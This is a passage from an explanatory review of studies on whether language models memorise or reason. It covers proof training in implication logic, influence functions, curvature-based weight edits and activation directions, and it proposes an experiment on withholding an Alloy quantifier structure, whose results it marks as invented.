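Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained models to prove statements in a logic whose only connective is "implies", using two axioms and the rule that P and "P implies Q" together give Q. One program generated the proofs used in this training, so the researchers knew which formulas appeared in them. Another program checked the models' answers.

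They also tried template transformation, which replaces a variable with a larger formula throughout a proof. For example, "p implies r" follows from "p implies q" and "q implies r", and the proof still works if "s implies t" replaces every q. The transformed proofs look different but have the same steps, which should help a model learn the steps instead of the symbols.

Xia and colleagues trained two Llama models on 9,000 proofs. The table shows the share of new problems for which each model wrote a valid proof. Depth measures how many reasoning steps build on one another.

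| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary training | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| Llama 8B, with template transformation | 98% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama 1B, ordinary training | 52% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama 1B, with template transformation | 54% | 30% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 67% | 48% | 26% |

Template transformation helped the larger model a lot on shorter proofs. With about 50 problems at each depth, the difference at depth 13 is only two proofs. Success on new formulas rules out copying a complete proof from the 9,000, but the model may still have reused familiar patterns of steps.

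Xia and colleagues also suggest that finding several valid proofs of one statement can be a sign of reasoning rather than memorisation. This is the same idea as counting equivalent Alloy formulas, and it has the same weakness. A proof in this system stays valid after adding an axiom that no later step uses, so a model could turn one remembered proof into endless different ones.

### Proposal: withhold a quantifier structure

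The experiment that best fits the question about Alloy would control which kinds of formula a model is trained on. This is only a proposal. Researchers would generate properties, each with an English description and formulas in several quantifier structures, and remove every formula that begins with `no x, y: S`, whatever the variables' names. They would then train a small model from scratch on the remaining data and ask it for formulas of the removed form. An existing model would be unsuitable because its training data probably includes that structure already.

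The training data would still include one-variable formulas with `no` and two-variable formulas with `all`. For irreflexivity, the model would have to get from the first of these to the second:

```
all x, y: S | x->y in r implies x != y     -- structure in the training data
no x, y: S | x->y in r and x = y           -- structure withheld, correct
no x, y: S | x->y in r implies x != y      -- structure withheld, wrong
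```

The last formula changes the quantifier but does not negate the condition. It is wrong for a single object with no arrows, where the relation is irreflexive but the formula is false. The researchers would also have to remove versions of the withheld structure that are written differently, such as `not some x, y: S` and `no x: S | some y: S`.

Removing formulas also leaves less to learn from, so a second model should train on data from which the researchers removed the same number of formulas at random. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

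| Training data | Correct formulas of the form `no x, y: S` |
|---|---|
| All formulas | 90% |
| Some formulas removed at random | 88% |
| All `no x, y: S` formulas removed | 70% |

The 18-point difference between the last two rows would be the benefit of having seen the structure, which is counterfactual memorisation for a whole group of formulas. The remaining 70% could not come from recalling formulas of that form. The model could still have combined `no` with a familiar two-variable condition, so the result would not distinguish recombination from understanding. To distinguish them, the researchers could ask the model to reject the wrong formula above and describe a relation that satisfies only one of the two formulas, wrong or correct.

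A model that fails a task may still have learned everything it needed. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained models on new biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled 97–100% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of questions that required chaining two of them. The researchers then copied a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, which raised accuracy to 18–54% with the most effective choice of layers. This is an upper limit, because they chose the layers by checking which ones worked, but it shows that models can store information without being able to use it reliably.

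### Tracing an answer to training documents

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The estimate is

influence ≈ *g*(answer)<sup>T</sup> × *H*<sup>−1</sup> × *g*(document)

Each *g* lists how quickly the loss on that text changes with each weight, and *H* describes how the loss curves around the current weights. The influence is positive if weight changes that help the model predict the document also help it predict the answer.

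*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The documents that influenced reasoning often showed a method instead. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers.

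This suggests the models had learned procedures and were not looking up answers. A language model that writes Alloy might similarly learn contraposition from many documents and apply it to a new formula. But Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, and they acknowledge that the rest could include rare but influential documents.

A later test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for its answers. EK-FAC, the version of influence functions that Ruis and colleagues used, found 70% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when it appeared in 50. On rules that the model had to apply to new cases, no method of this type found more than 32%. Simple sums such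 as 7 − 4 = 3 appear in very many documents, so the drop for repeated facts may partly explain why answers to the arithmetic questions rarely ranked highly, but it does not explain why documents about slopes did.

Yu and colleagues changed how they calculated influence and counted only the most relevant tokens in each document, which improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points on average, depending on the method. Definitions of transitivity appear in many wordings, so any attempt to trace Alloy formulas should include both changes. It should also include a keyword search, which did well in most of Yu and colleagues' tests.

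### Removing recitation from the weights

Researchers can also damage a model's memory and test which abilities remain. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for combinations of weights that matter for only a few texts. Changing weights used for many texts raises the average loss sharply (high curvature), while changing weights used for one memorised passage has little effect on it (low curvature). The researchers removed the low-curvature parts of some weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

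Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. For memorised historical quotations, a separate test, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
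| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

Logical reasoning therefore seems to depend much less than recitation on the parts that Merullo and colleagues removed. Mathematics is harder to classify. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The original model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with specialised weights that it rarely uses for other text.

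The tests included Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" with "and", "or" and "not". A correct answer after the edit does not always reflect sound reasoning. In one example that Merullo and colleagues print, the edit corrected the final answer, but the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true. It reaches the right answer only because it then combines this result with "and False".

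Researchers could apply the same edit to an open model and ask for Alloy formulas before and after. If the model lost the textbook definitions but could still write formulas for new properties, it had plausibly been recalling the definitions. If it kept them, the result would be less informative, because a definition as common as `r.r in r` could survive the edit even if the model had only memorised it. Common facts survived the edit much better than rare ones. Accuracy on questions about which person runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on some common types of fact hardly changed.

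### One direction for reasoning

At each token, a model's internal state is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that the point's position along one direction in this space is linked to whether the model reasons or relies on memory. It also reports that moving the state along this direction while the model answers can reduce reasoning errors. If the link held for individual answers, we could check whether a model was recalling or deriving each formula as it wrote it.

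*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same after further training. The test used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. One direction separated the two groups almost perfectly, both in the original model and in a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. But the best direction changed with training, and the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Researchers would therefore have to find the direction again after each round of training.

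A simpler program that used only the words in each question separated the groups with 96% accuracy. This weakens the case for using the direction to detect memory, because the direction may partly reflect the difference between mathematics problems and trivia questions. Nabi avoids equating factual questions with memorisation, since a model can sometimes answer them by reasoning. A model can also recall the answer to a mathematics problem. All requests for Alloy formulas are the same type of task, so a direction that separates types of task might give every answer a similar score.

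### Finding the origin of one answer

Xie and colleagues tried to tell how a model arrived at individual answers within one type of task. They took training puzzles that the model had solved, labelled each by whether the model still solved it after the puzzle was changed, and trained classifiers to predict the labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers that used the text of the puzzles and answers scored 0.63–0.79, and the best classifier based on Llama's internal state scored 0.70. These scores are better than chance, but the classifiers are too unreliable for deciding how a model arrived at a particular answer. The labels are also uncertain, because a model can fail a changed puzzle through an ordinary slip.

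Controlled training could provide better labels. Researchers could train a model on formulas for half of a set of invented properties, then ask it for formulas for all of them. They could look for an internal difference between correct answers in the two halves and test whether it holds for properties they had not used to find it. Even then, the model might work out an answer it could have recalled, so the labels would show what it had seen in training, but not necessarily how it produced the answer.

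None of these experiments asked a model to write Alloy formulas. The closest are the Boolean proofs, which are fully formal but have no quantifiers, and the knights and knaves puzzles, which put similar logic into English. The models tested are also much smaller than the leading ones. Size could affect the results in either direction. The larger Olmo 3 model memorised 20–70% more functions by behaviour than the smaller one, but the larger Llama model was much better at proofs.

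This work is difficult to repeat with the largest models because it requires so much computing. Zhang and colleagues needed 400 training runs per collection for models of about 112 million parameters. Ranking all the training data for even one question would have taken Ruis and colleagues about as much computing as the original training. Training a specialised model only on generated Alloy would take much less computing, but it could show only what this kind of training can produce.
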